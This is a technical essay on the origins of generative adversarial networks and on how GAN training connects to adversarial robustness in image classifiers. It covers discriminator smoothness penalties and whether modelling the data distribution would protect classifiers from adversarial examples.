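Another reviewer questioned the claim that intractable calculations were what held generative models back. The reviewer wrote that even with perfect inference and exact maximum likelihood, it was unclear that such models would be very useful for tasks like image labelling. This gave the authors a clear opportunity to explain what generative models could do for classifiers. They answered that they "do not claim that generative models should be good for image labeling", only that such models could be useful. They gave speech recognition, machine translation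 and speech synthesis as possible applications.

If the inventors of GANs had designed them to repair image classifiers, they would have had strong reason to say so in this reply. The conference limited the whole reply to 6,000 characters, but there was room for a sentence about fooled classifiers, and it would have answered the objection much better than what they wrote.

The remaining reviewer did ask about the origins of GANs, but in relation to predictability minimisation (PM) rather than adversarial examples. In PM, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1992, one network is trained to predict the hidden units of another, which is trained to make them unpredictable. The reviewer wondered whether GANs should be called "inverse PM". The authors replied that each network in PM had its own objective, whereas the two networks in a GAN play a single game with one value function.

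They also warned that the final paper would probably keep its long review of earlier work, because the reviewer and people who had written to them wanted more citations. They rewrote much of that review for the proceedings. The new version has a passage on predictability minimisation, followed immediately by a paragraph on adversarial examples. No reviewer had asked for this paragraph. Perhaps readers of the preprint had raised the subject, though the authors don't say who had been confused.

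"Generative Adversarial Nets" (Goodfellow et al., 2014) describes adversarial examples as mainly a tool for analysing the strange behaviour of neural networks, and "not a mechanism for training a generative model". An adversarial attack changes a single image, whereas training a GAN changes the weights of a generator, which has no original image to stay close to.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" makes one connection between the subjects, which is that adversarial examples suggest GAN training "could be inefficient". They show that a modern classifier can confidently recognise a class in an image that has none of the features a person would look for. The discriminator is also a classifier, so a generator might fool it with patterns that look like nothing to a person. Other researchers later tested whether this happens in practice.

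The claim that adversarial examples motivated GANs is hard to reconcile with "Generative Adversarial Nets", the paper that introduced GANs. The only paragraph on adversarial examples in either version treats them as a possible obstacle to the method and does not suggest that GANs might be a solution.

### Later lists of reasons

Goodfellow presented GANs at a NIPS workshop in December 2014. One of his 38 slides lists reasons to want generative models: they can turn text into speech, French into English or an image into a segmented image, simulate an environment for planning and reinforcement learning, and make use of unlabelled data. On two later slides, he suggests ways of using a GAN to help a classifier. In one, the generator and discriminator train on a large unlabelled collection, and the discriminator then gets a new last layer and continues training on a small labelled set, which would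 reduce the number of labels needed. He doesn't mention robustness or adversarial examples anywhere in the talk.

In the same month, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy released their linear explanation of adversarial examples. They had also found that a generatively trained model could be fooled. Goodfellow was therefore working on both subjects at once, which makes it more telling that he did not present one as the answer to the other.

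In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) gave more reasons to study generative models. He conceded that they seem only to produce more images, which the world already has plenty of, but argued that they test our ability to handle complicated probability distributions, can simulate possible futures for reinforcement learning, and can learn when most labels are missing. They also suit tasks with several right answers. A model trained to predict the next frame of a video by minimising average error blends all the plausible frames, and in his example of a turning head the ears almost vanish. A GAN can produce one sharp frame instead. Some tasks also require realistic images, such as increasing the resolution of a photograph.

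In the same tutorial, Goodfellow wrote that GANs were designed to avoid several disadvantages of other generative models. A GAN produces all the pixels of an image in parallel, places few restrictions on the generator, and needs neither a Markov chain nor a lower bound on the likelihood.

Some of the tutorial's list must be hindsight. To show how slow it is to generate data one value at a time, Goodfellow cited WaveNet, a 2016 speech model that took two minutes to produce one second of audio. He also compared GANs with variational autoencoders, though he and his co-authors had written in "Generative Adversarial Nets" that they developed their method without knowing of the general backpropagation rules behind those models. The tutorial is therefore an imperfect record of what the group was thinking in 2014. But if Goodfellow had thought robustness was one of the benefits, a list that had grown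 for two years would have been a natural place to add it, and he did not.

### Goodfellow's accounts of the invention

The fullest account is in Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), an interview by the art publication's editor, Peter Bauman. Bauman gives the date as 26 May 2014, which Goodfellow says sounds right. At a going-away party in a Montreal bar, some fellow students asked Goodfellow for programming advice. They wanted a generator that would produce photographs, and they planned to judge its output by checking the average brightness of the pixels, then the correlation between every pair, and then the product of every triplet.

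Goodfellow told them that the triplets would never fit in the memory of a graphics processor. An image of 1,000 pixels has about half a million pairs and 166 million triplets, and a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, has 4.8 billion triplets. He suggested that a second neural network could learn which features to look at, perhaps a thousand of them, instead of working through a fixed list. In this account, the second network was introduced to save memory and became the discriminator.

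Goodfellow's friends objected that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the same loop. He went home and tried it anyway. He reused the code of a supervised model from an earlier paper as the discriminator and reversed a copy of it to make the generator. The generator produced handwritten digits on the first attempt.

Goodfellow explained why his friends were so doubtful in the *Ian Goodfellow* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He and many others in the laboratory had worked with deep Boltzmann machines. Training one involves two processes, which correspond to the two terms of the slope given above. One makes the training data more probable, and the other draws samples from the model and makes those less probable. This worked on MNIST, but the group could not keep the two processes in step on colour photographs. His friends expected the discriminator and the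 generator to fall out of step in the same way.

Two other accounts agree on the main point. In *Heroes of Deep Learning*, insideHPC's transcript of an interview by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, Goodfellow recalls that he knew the weaknesses of all the existing generative models and was looking for something that avoided them all. MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) traces the idea to the same bar and to the friends' project to get a computer to create photos by itself.

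These accounts are memories told three to eleven years after the event, and some details differ. In the magazine's account, Goodfellow coded into the early hours, whereas he told Le Random that he stayed up for only an hour after getting home. But the accounts agree about the problem under discussion, and they fit the reasons the group wrote down within weeks of the event.

Ng and Fridman both asked Goodfellow about adversarial examples, separately from asking how he had invented GANs. He told Ng that they were the beginning of a new field of machine-learning security. He told Fridman that he had at first seen them mostly as revealing a big problem with machine learning, and had later come to see them more as a security liability. He did not say in either interview that GANs had been a response to that problem.

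Generative modelling was once meant to help classifiers learn in the first place. According to Le Random's interview, Goodfellow and his colleagues had worked on generative models for years before GANs, partly because they hoped that learning to generate data would prepare a model for supervised tasks. By 2014, classifiers had turned out not to need that preparation.

### Whether there was an influence

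Adversarial examples were not the motive for GANs, but they may still have influenced them. Goodfellow worked on both subjects within a single year, and both have "adversarial" in their names. It would be surprising if he had kept them entirely separate in his thinking.

The calculations are also closely related, since both use a gradient with respect to the input. Training a GAN's generator involves computing how the discriminator's output changes with each pixel of a generated image, then using the chain rule to get the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. Anyone who had computed attacks on classifiers would have found this calculation familiar.

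In the preprint, Goodfellow and colleagues placed GANs in a line of work on "generative machines", which learn to produce samples and are trained by backpropagation. Their examples included generative stochastic networks and the variational autoencoder. These precedents are enough to explain the technique without adversarial examples. Adversarial examples may still have influenced the invention, but nothing the team wrote in 2014 supports this, and neither do Goodfellow's later accounts.

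The shared word "adversarial" is weaker evidence than it seems that adversarial examples were the reason for GANs. An adversarial example is made by someone who wants a classifier to fail, whereas the adversary in a GAN is the other network in a game. Goodfellow explained in the tutorial that GANs are called adversarial because game theory is useful for analysing them, and that one could equally see the discriminator as a teacher, since it shows the generator how to improve. He listed the defence of models against adversarial examples under the heading "Other games", next to game-playing programs such as AlphaGo.

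A second shared term, "adversarial training", has probably made the confusion worse. In research on robustness it means training a classifier on perturbed inputs, but it can also mean training a generator against a discriminator. A NIPS 2016 workshop on "adversarial training" had an invited talk called "How to train a GAN". Goodfellow still used the term in that sense in 2025, when he told Le Random that adversarial training remained a component of many image generators. A student who meets both uses could easily conclude that GANs are a defence against adversarial examples.

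Research on adversarial examples affected GANs in one documented case, when it contributed to the way people train them two years after Goodfellow had the idea. In the 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow recommended training the discriminator towards a target of 0.9 for real images instead of 1. He wrote that deep classifiers tend to be overconfident, especially on adversarially constructed inputs, and cited his own paper with Shlens and Szegedy. He and David Warde-Farley, another of the GAN authors, had since shown that softening the targets in this way can make a classifier less vulnerable to adversarial examples. He inferred that it should also help a discriminator to resist the generator.

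### A reason in hindsight

GANs were not designed as a defence against adversarial examples, so nobody can justify using them as one by appealing to their original purpose. The history does not show whether adversarial examples are a good reason to use GANs.

The original design does give some reason for caution about using the discriminator to identify unnatural images, since its training includes no real images that an attacker has slightly altered. Successful training would not help either. In the ideal outcome that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image, so it can no longer identify unnatural ones. Actual training stops well short of this, but the discriminator is still only a means of producing a good generator.

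The generator could still supply a classifier with additional training images, but Goodfellow doubted the simplest version of this idea. He told Fridman that he had never heard of it working and knew of no reason why a GAN should generalise better than a classifier trained on the same data. He thought combining samples from many generative models was more promising, since each might generalise differently. These remarks were about accuracy on ordinary images, so they do not settle whether generated images could help a classifier resist an attacker.

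## How a GAN is trained and what a fooled discriminator does to it

A GAN's generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into an image G(z), and its discriminator D gives any image x a probability D(x) of being real. Goodfellow and colleagues trained both networks on a single quantity, the value function:

V(D, G) = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The first average is over real images and the second over random vectors. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V, which means giving real images probabilities near 1 and generated ones probabilities near 0. It adjusts the generator's weights to lower V. Apart from its sign, V is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with two classes, "real" and "generated", so a discriminator learns much as a network that tells 3s from 7s does.

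### The training loop

In principle, the discriminator should reach its best possible state before each change to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues judged this too expensive, and expected it to cause overfitting on a finite set of images. They alternated instead:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of random vectors, and take a gradient step on the discriminator's weights to raise V. Do this k times.
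2. Draw a new batch of random vectors, and take one gradient step on the generator's weights to lower V.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" uses k = 1 discriminator step per generator step, the choice that takes the least computation. Real images are used only in the discriminator step, so the generator learns about them only through the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input.

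This signal is very weak early in training, when generated images look nothing like real ones and D(G(z)) is therefore close to zero. If s is the discriminator's score before it becomes a probability, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, which is only 0.01 in magnitude when D = 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope of 1 − D, or 0.99. This non-saturating loss has the same solution as the original, but its signal here is 99 times as strong.

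### What the game would converge to

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Let p_data(x) be the probability of an image among real images and p_g(x) its probability among generated ones. The image contributes p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D) to V, and setting the slope with respect to D to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose only two images exist, A and B. Real data contain A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the generator produces each half the time. The best discriminator gives A a probability of 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 and B a probability of 0.2/0.7 = 0.286. The value is then

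0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 = −1.285

If the generator matched the data, the best discriminator would answer ½ for both images and the value would be −log 4, or −1.386. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value any generator can reach against a best discriminator, and that only a perfect match reaches it. The excess over the minimum is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

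V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

The divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the data and the generator from their 50–50 mixture, which here is (0.65, 0.35). It is 0.051, and twice that accounts for the gap between −1.285 and −1.386.

The example also shows why the discriminator has to keep changing. If it stays at 0.615 and 0.286, the generator lowers V by producing A more often, and V keeps falling past 80% until the generator produces only A. The best discriminator against that generator gives A only 0.444 and B 1, so the generator can then lower V by producing B again. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long against an unchanging discriminator would map many random vectors to the same image, a failure now known as mode collapse.

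"Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that training converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's probabilities are updated directly in small steps. The paper acknowledges that the proof does not cover actual training, which updates a network's weights instead.

### The two games compared

Adversarial training, in the min-max form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, is also a game with two players.

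| | Adversarial training | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Outer player, which minimises | Classifier, by changing its weights | Generator, by changing its weights |
| Inner player, which maximises | Attacker, by changing the pixels of one image at a time | Discriminator, by changing its weights |
| Constraint | Each altered image stays within ε of a real one | No original image and no budget; the generator can make whatever its network allows |
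| Labels | The classes, such as 3 and 7 | Real or generated |
| Ideal outcome | Correct labels everywhere within the budget | Generated images distributed like real ones, and D = ½ |
| What the user keeps | The classifier | The generator |

Adversarial training and GAN training are both games between an outer and an inner player, and in both the user keeps the outer one. In adversarial training this is the classifier. In a GAN it is the generator, while the discriminator, which is a classifier, is the inner player and is usually discarded after training. Goodfellow and colleagues called the discriminator the "adversary", but people who know adversarial examples tend to see the generator as the attacker. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, describes GANs as models that "generate adversarial examples" and gives better discriminators as the generator's goal, when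 they are a means of training the generator.

A standard GAN therefore gives its user a sampler, not a label classifier or a density, and does not by itself fix a classifier that small changes to its input can fool.

### A discriminator that also predicts classes

One GAN variant does produce a label classifier. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues added a "generated" class to a classifier with K classes. The probability that an image is real is one minus the probability of this extra class. The training loss has a supervised part, the usual cross-entropy on labelled images, and an unsupervised part, the GAN value function with its sign reversed. Unlabelled real images can also be used for training, since each must belong to one of the K original classes.

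Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the extra class can have a fixed score of 0. With scores l₁ to l_K for the real classes, the discriminator becomes

D(x) = Z(x) / (Z(x) + 1), where Z(x) = exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_K)

Scores of 2 for "3" and 0 for "7" give Z = 8.39 and a probability of 0.89 that the image is real. Scores of −3 and −5 give the same 88% to 12% split between the digits, but a probability of only 0.05 that the image is real. So the classifier can reject an input that looks like neither digit, much as a generative classifier could reject the picture of a shoe.

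This is still weaker than knowing p(x). In the ideal solution that Salimans and colleagues derive, Z(x) equals p_data(x)/p_g(x), so the network learns how probable an image is under the data relative to the current generator. If the generator becomes perfect, Z is 1 for every image and gives no information about p(x). Like any standard GAN discriminator, the network also never trains on real images that an attacker has altered.

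Salimans and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of labels a classifier needs, and on MNIST they trained with as few as 20. Different methods gave the best classifiers and the best images. Minibatch discrimination compares the images in a batch and penalises the generator if they are too similar. People told its digits from real ones in only 52.4% of cases, but it did not work at all for training the classifier. Feature matching trains the generator to reproduce the average activations that real images cause in a middle layer of the discriminator. It gave strong classifiers, but its digits were easy to recognise as fake. Salimans and colleagues did not fully understand why the methods differed in this way. The result suggests that how realistic a generator's images look is a poor guide to whether it will improve a classifier.

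### How a generator can exploit its discriminator

If a generator learned to fool its discriminator as an attacker would, training would become inefficient in the way Goodfellow and colleagues warned of in 2014. For example, a linear discriminator for CIFAR-10 whose 3,072 weights all have size 0.05 might give a poor generated image a 12% probability of being real. Moving every pixel value by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score would increase that probability to nearly 75%, though a person would see the same poor image. A generator that learns to add this pattern to its output lowers its loss without making better pictures. The discriminator can learn to reject the pattern, but another may work equally well. Liu and Hsieh (2018) argue in *Rob-GAN* that the game may then go on indefinitely.

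A generator is in some ways less dangerous than an attacker, because it has to produce its patterns for all random vectors with one set of weights, and because the discriminator keeps learning. The discriminator's learning seems to matter. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* that a generator can exploit a fixed network used to judge its images, which leaves artefacts in them, and that training the network alongside the generator reduces the problem.

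Other researchers thought this was not enough. *Robust Generative Adversarial Network* (2020) trains the discriminator on the hardest distributions close to the real and generated ones, on the view that a fragile discriminator misleads the generator. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) examines whether generators can produce adversarial examples for their discriminators and adds a one-step attack on both real and generated images to each training round.

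### Limiting the slope

The most common remedy limits how fast the discriminator's score can change as its input changes. A discriminator is L-Lipschitz if any perturbation of length ε changes its score by at most Lε.

GAN researchers adopted this limit on the slope for a different reason. In the Wasserstein GAN, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2017, the discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and is trained to make the average score of real images exceed that of generated images by as much as possible. Without the limit, it could make the gap ten times as large just by multiplying every score by ten. The first version enforced the limit by keeping every weight within a fixed interval, which Chen calls a crude method that can reduce the network's capacity.

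A gradient penalty acts on the slope directly. The usual form, which *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) sets out, picks a random point x̃ on the line between a real and a generated image and adds to the loss

λ E[ (‖∇D(x̃)‖₂ − 1)² ]

where λ sets the strength. This pushes the slope towards 1 at the sampled points. Even a penalty of exactly zero would guarantee nothing away from the lines between real and generated images, where an attacker is free to search.

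Spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope everywhere. As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains, the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. Dividing the matrix by this value limits that factor to 1. Rectifiers don't stretch changes either, so a plain stack of such layers is 1-Lipschitz, whereas the bound for AlexNet is roughly 800,000.

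But even a 1-Lipschitz discriminator can be fooled. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74. The discriminator's score may therefore change by up to 1.74, enough to raise the image's estimated probability of being real from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Training the discriminator against attacks

Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, used tools from research on adversarial examples. They call a discriminator robust if perturbations shorter than δ change its score on generated images by less than ε on average. They proved that the generator's objective is then smooth too. If ℓ(G) is the value of the game when the discriminator responds as well as it can, and u is any such perturbation of the generator's output, then

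|ℓ(G) − ℓ(G + u)| < εC

where C is the average slope of the loss, at most 1 for the original GAN and for the Wasserstein GAN. The proof is short. Take the best discriminator for G and use it on G + u instead. Its scores hardly change, so it still achieves almost ℓ(G), and the best discriminator for G + u must do at least as well. Exchanging the roles of G and G + u gives the bound in the other direction.

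Their one-dimensional example shows why limiting the discriminator's sensitivity helps. All the real data lie at 0 and all the generated data at θ. An unconstrained discriminator separates the two perfectly whether θ is 0.01 or 2, so the objective is flat and gives the generator no direction to move in. With the limit, the objective depends on how far θ is from 0.

In practice, Zhou and Krähenbühl subtract a penalty from the discriminator's objective. Their adversarial regularisation is

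λ E[ max over ‖v‖ < δ of (D(G(z)) − D(G(z) + v))² ]

and they approximate the maximum with one step along the normalised gradient. A stronger version, robust feature matching, penalises changes in the activations of the discriminator's second-to-last layer instead of changes in its score, and also penalises large weights in the last layer. They judged the images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a trained classifier extracts from real and generated images. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10 they found:

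| Loss | No penalty | Random noise | Gradient penalty | Adversarial regularisation | Robust feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 34.25 | 32.28 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| Least squares | 32.03 | 32.89 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| Wasserstein | 41.58 | 49.80 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |

Robust feature matching beat the gradient penalty with every loss. Adversarial regularisation did worse than the gradient penalty with the Wasserstein loss, the one loss not covered by the paper's proof about the penalty's effect. A later experiment used 55 random combinations of loss, architecture and training settings, and trained each separately with no penalty, random noise, the gradient penalty and robust feature matching. Robust feature matching was best in 37 of the combinations and worst in 3.

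It is less clear that the gains come from preventing exploitation. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, random noise alone improved the original GAN's FID from 34.63 to 14.23, compared with 12.04 for adversarial regularisation. With the least-squares loss, noise did slightly better than adversarial regularisation, at 14.06 against 15.60. Since random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, much of the benefit on faces probably comes from smoothing in general. A stronger attack also worsened the FID on CIFAR-10 with the original loss, from 24.06 to 26.00, when PGD replaced the one-step attack in adversarial regularisation.

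Liu and Hsieh designed Rob-GAN to improve both the generator and a label classifier. Its discriminator has two outputs, one for real or generated and one for the class. A PGD attack perturbs the real images before they reach the discriminator, so the discriminator is trained against a generator and an attacker at once. Afterwards, they fine-tune only the class output on perturbed real and generated images.

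They had two reasons to combine the games. Adversarial training works much better on training images than on test images. When they measured the slope of the loss with respect to the input, it settled at a low level on training images and kept growing on test images. A generator could supply further images from nearly the same distribution, and so spread the protection beyond the training set. The other reason concerns the generator. For a change Δw in its weights to turn a clearly fake image into one that passes as real, it must satisfy

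1 ≲ L_D × L_G × ‖Δw‖

where L_D and L_G are the Lipschitz constants of the discriminator and the generator. If L_D is large, a tiny change can be enough, and Liu and Hsieh conclude that the generator will learn slowly. The inequality only permits tiny changes, though, and doesn't show that training will choose them.

Adding generated images to adversarial training raised a ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 29.6% to 36.4% under what they call a strong attack. Their other main test used 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. They scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so the largest change below, 0.03, is about 4/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

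| Largest pixel change | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| 0.01 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| 0.02 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| 0.03 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

Rob-GAN is ahead in every row, but most of its lead is already there without an attack. Of the unaltered images that each model labels correctly, about 41% are still labelled correctly under the largest attack with adversarial training, and 42% with Rob-GAN. Under the smallest attack, the shares are 91% with adversarial training and 78% with Rob-GAN. On this dataset, the generator helped to produce a more accurate classifier, but its correct answers were no harder to change. The figures come from PGD alone, two years before AutoAttack, so a stronger attack might lower them.

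The attack also helped the generator. Liu and Hsieh report that training converged three to seven times as fast, and at 64 pixels their generator outperformed SN-GAN, a leading model that used spectral normalisation, within 25 passes through the data. Each pass takes more computation than in an ordinary GAN because PGD has to run on every real image, so the speedup in computing time is smaller.

### Smoothness in recent GANs

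GAN researchers still limit the discriminator's slope, but several have changed the target. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) penalise the squared length of the gradient on real images (R₁) and on generated images (R₂), which pushes both gradients towards 0. They explain why the older target of 1 prevents convergence. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat, which means that it gives every image the same answer and so can't be fooled by changing an image. Any remaining slope pushes the generator away from the solution.

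Huang and colleagues tested the penalties on StackedMNIST, where the data have 1,000 equally common modes. With R₁ alone, training diverged at every strength they tried, because the gradient on generated images exploded. With both penalties and the original loss, training was stable, but the generator produced only 693 of the modes. Switching to a "relativistic" loss, which compares each generated image's score with a real image's, let it produce all 1,000. The resulting model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75 on 256-pixel photographs of faces, better than the 3.78 of the widely used StyleGAN2.

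Training with such a penalty means differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, estimate the penalty by adding a little Gaussian noise to an image and squaring the change in the discriminator's score. A single draw of noise is a poor guide to the direction in which the score changes fastest, but the average squared change over many draws is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. They did this for only a quarter of the images in each batch and saw no loss of quality. *AgentGarten* (2026) computes the exact penalty, and reduces the computation needed by building the discriminator from a frozen network with a small trainable part on top.

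A smoothness penalty alone did not stabilise the transformers that Lin and colleagues trained. After 20 epochs, FID was still above 170 at all three penalty strengths. Adding a loss that keeps each generated image close to its starting noise lowered it to 54 over the same number of epochs, and their best single-step models eventually reached 1.94 on ImageNet. They think training was unstable because noise can be matched to images in many ways, and an ordinary generator keeps drifting between them. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, also found that training became less stable as they enlarged their networks, and dealt with it by adjusting the learning rate to the network's width.

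Gradient penalties may not always be necessary. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin and colleagues used a discriminator to improve existing flow-matching models, which turn noise into images along a learned path. The discriminator evaluates the direction of each small movement along the path instead of a finished image, and training worked without gradient penalties. Ten epochs of this training lowered one model's FID on ImageNet from 8.26 to 3.63, while ten more epochs of its original training raised it to 8.64.

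Researchers have not agreed on how smooth a discriminator should be. *Probabilistic operator learning* (2025) penalises the gradient only where its length exceeds a chosen L. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that as L grows the best discriminator approaches one that depends only on the ratio of the two densities, whereas with a small L it depends more on distances between images. Raising L gradually during training might combine the advantages of both, but this is only a suggestion.

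All these methods aim at a better generator, and they need little smoothness by the standards of robust classification. Zhou and Krähenbühl used perturbations with an L2 length of 0.05, about a thirty-fifth of the length that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. Robustness at the larger budget may be much harder to achieve in a network that distinguishes real from generated images. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) reports attempts to train stand-alone detectors of generated images against PGD at 8/255. The loss stayed near 0.69, the value for a detector that outputs ½ for every image, and training also failed at smaller budgets. Unlike a discriminator, these detectors were not trained alongside a generator. But telling real from generated images can depend on very faint traces, which an attacker with a budget of 8/255 may be able to erase.

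## Whether knowing the data distribution would make a classifier robust

The argument for modelling the data has three premises:

1. A classifier trained only to separate classes has learned nothing about inputs unlike its training data, so it may give any answer there with any confidence.
2. Adversarial examples are inputs of this kind.
3. An accurate model of p(x) would give such inputs a low probability, so a program could reject them or discount the classifier's answer.

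There is good evidence that classifiers are unconstrained away from natural inputs. The other two premises are much less certain, and they are false in some cases where the distribution is known exactly.

### Confident answers to meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network would label with confidence, without starting from a natural photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class and makes a random change to one of them. The changed image then replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher.

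Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures. When each pixel could change separately, the images looked like television static. Within 50 generations, there were such images for every digit that an MNIST network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static, with a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 ImageNet classes after 20,000 generations. When small pattern-generating networks drew the images instead, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, though people would not have recognised the objects.

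The leading explanation in "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" is that a discriminative model divides up the whole input space, so the region it gives to a class may be far larger than the region the class's examples occupy. The paper argues that a generative model's p(x) could expose the fooling images, but this could not be tested because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet.

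Goodfellow and colleagues found errors without searching for inputs that would cause them. In an appendix to their paper on the linear explanation, they gave MNIST classifiers 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Error on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
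| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear softmax classifier | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | – |

An RBF (radial-basis-function) network responds only near particular points, so its output roughly indicates where the data lie. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. This is roughly what the argument from p(x) predicts. However, RBF units handle ordinary variation in the input poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models of this type, every one that resisted the attack had a high error on its training set.

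More recent networks also confidently classify far too wide a range of images. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images a standard ImageNet network confidently assigns to a class vary in over 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, whereas natural images vary in about 20.

None of this shows that adversarial examples lie in the same empty regions. A fooling image resembles nothing in the training set, whereas an adversarial example is by definition close to a natural image. About half the pixel values of the noise in Goodfellow's test were negative, so it was not a valid image.

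Training experiments also suggest that learning to recognise one kind of strange input gives little protection against others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but a single gradient step applied to the noise still fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images and retrained. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this made no difference. On ImageNet, the median confidence of new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had learned to detect how the images were drawn, so it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same kind of pattern-generating network into the new class.

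### Two classes with known distributions

If we choose the data distribution ourselves, we can model it exactly. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Every pixel has a mean of +0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B, and the classes are equally common.

The Bayes classifier then adds up the pixels and answers A if the total is positive. For class A, the total has a mean of 784 × 0.1 = 78.4 and a standard deviation of √784 = 28, so the mean is 2.8 standard deviations above zero. The classifier is right with probability Φ(2.8), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. No classifier can be more accurate on unaltered images.

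An attacker who may change each pixel by ε should move all of them towards the other class:

| Largest change per pixel | Mean total for class A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | −78.4 | 0.3% |

The larger change is only a fifth of the standard deviation of a single pixel. At 0.1, no other classifier would do better than 50%, because the attacker can move both classes onto the same distribution.

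Knowing the exact p(x) doesn't reveal the attack either. After a shift of 0.2, images from class A have exactly the distribution of class B, so they are as probable as any natural image. After a shift of 0.1 they lie between the classes, but their density hardly changes. An image's squared distance from its class mean averages 784, with a standard deviation of about 40, and the shift adds only 8 on average.

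The best classifier is vulnerable because the classes differ by a small amount in each of many pixels. If they differed in only one pixel, with means of ±2.8 there and 0 elsewhere, the best classifier would still be right 99.7% of the time, and changing each pixel by 0.2 would lower this only to 99.5%.

Real images presumably contain both kinds of difference. Suppose we add one strong pixel, with means of ±3, to the 784 faint ones. Bayes' rule uses all 785 and is right 99.998% of the time, but a change of 0.2 per pixel lowers its accuracy to 55%. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel is right 99.9% of the time, and still right 99.7% of the time under the same attack. A robust classifier therefore exists, but applying Bayes' rule to the exact densities does not produce it, because Bayes' rule maximises accuracy on unaltered images. The faint pixels are non-robust features in the sense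 of Ilyas and colleagues. Someone who knew the distribution could work out that it is better to ignore them, but only by solving the min-max problem of adversarial training.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a limit on how much optimizing for robustness instead of accuracy can move a classifier's boundary. They consider two classes, unlimited data and a classifier whose boundary can take any shape, and they assume that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The boundary of the best robust classifier then stays within a constant times √ε of the Bayes boundary, or within a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. Earlier results had shown that robustness and accuracy conflict for linear classifiers, and this one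 suggests that the conflict was partly due to the restriction to straight boundaries.

For small budgets, then, the data distribution nearly determines where a robust classifier should put its boundary. This partly supports learning the distribution, but the theorem is hard to apply to images. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the dimension d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and multiplying that by a budget of 8/255 gives about 96. A pixel value can change by at most 1, so the bound rules nothing out unless the rest of the constant is very small. The version for finite data needs on the order of (1/ε)^(Cd) samples, where C lies between 1.5 and 3. For 10 pixels, with ε = 0.1 and C = 2, this is 10²⁰ images.

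A boundary in the right place does not guarantee robustness either, because many images may lie close to it. In the example with 784 faint pixels, the Bayes boundary is also the best robust boundary for any ε below 0.1, but robust accuracy still falls towards 50% as ε approaches 0.1.

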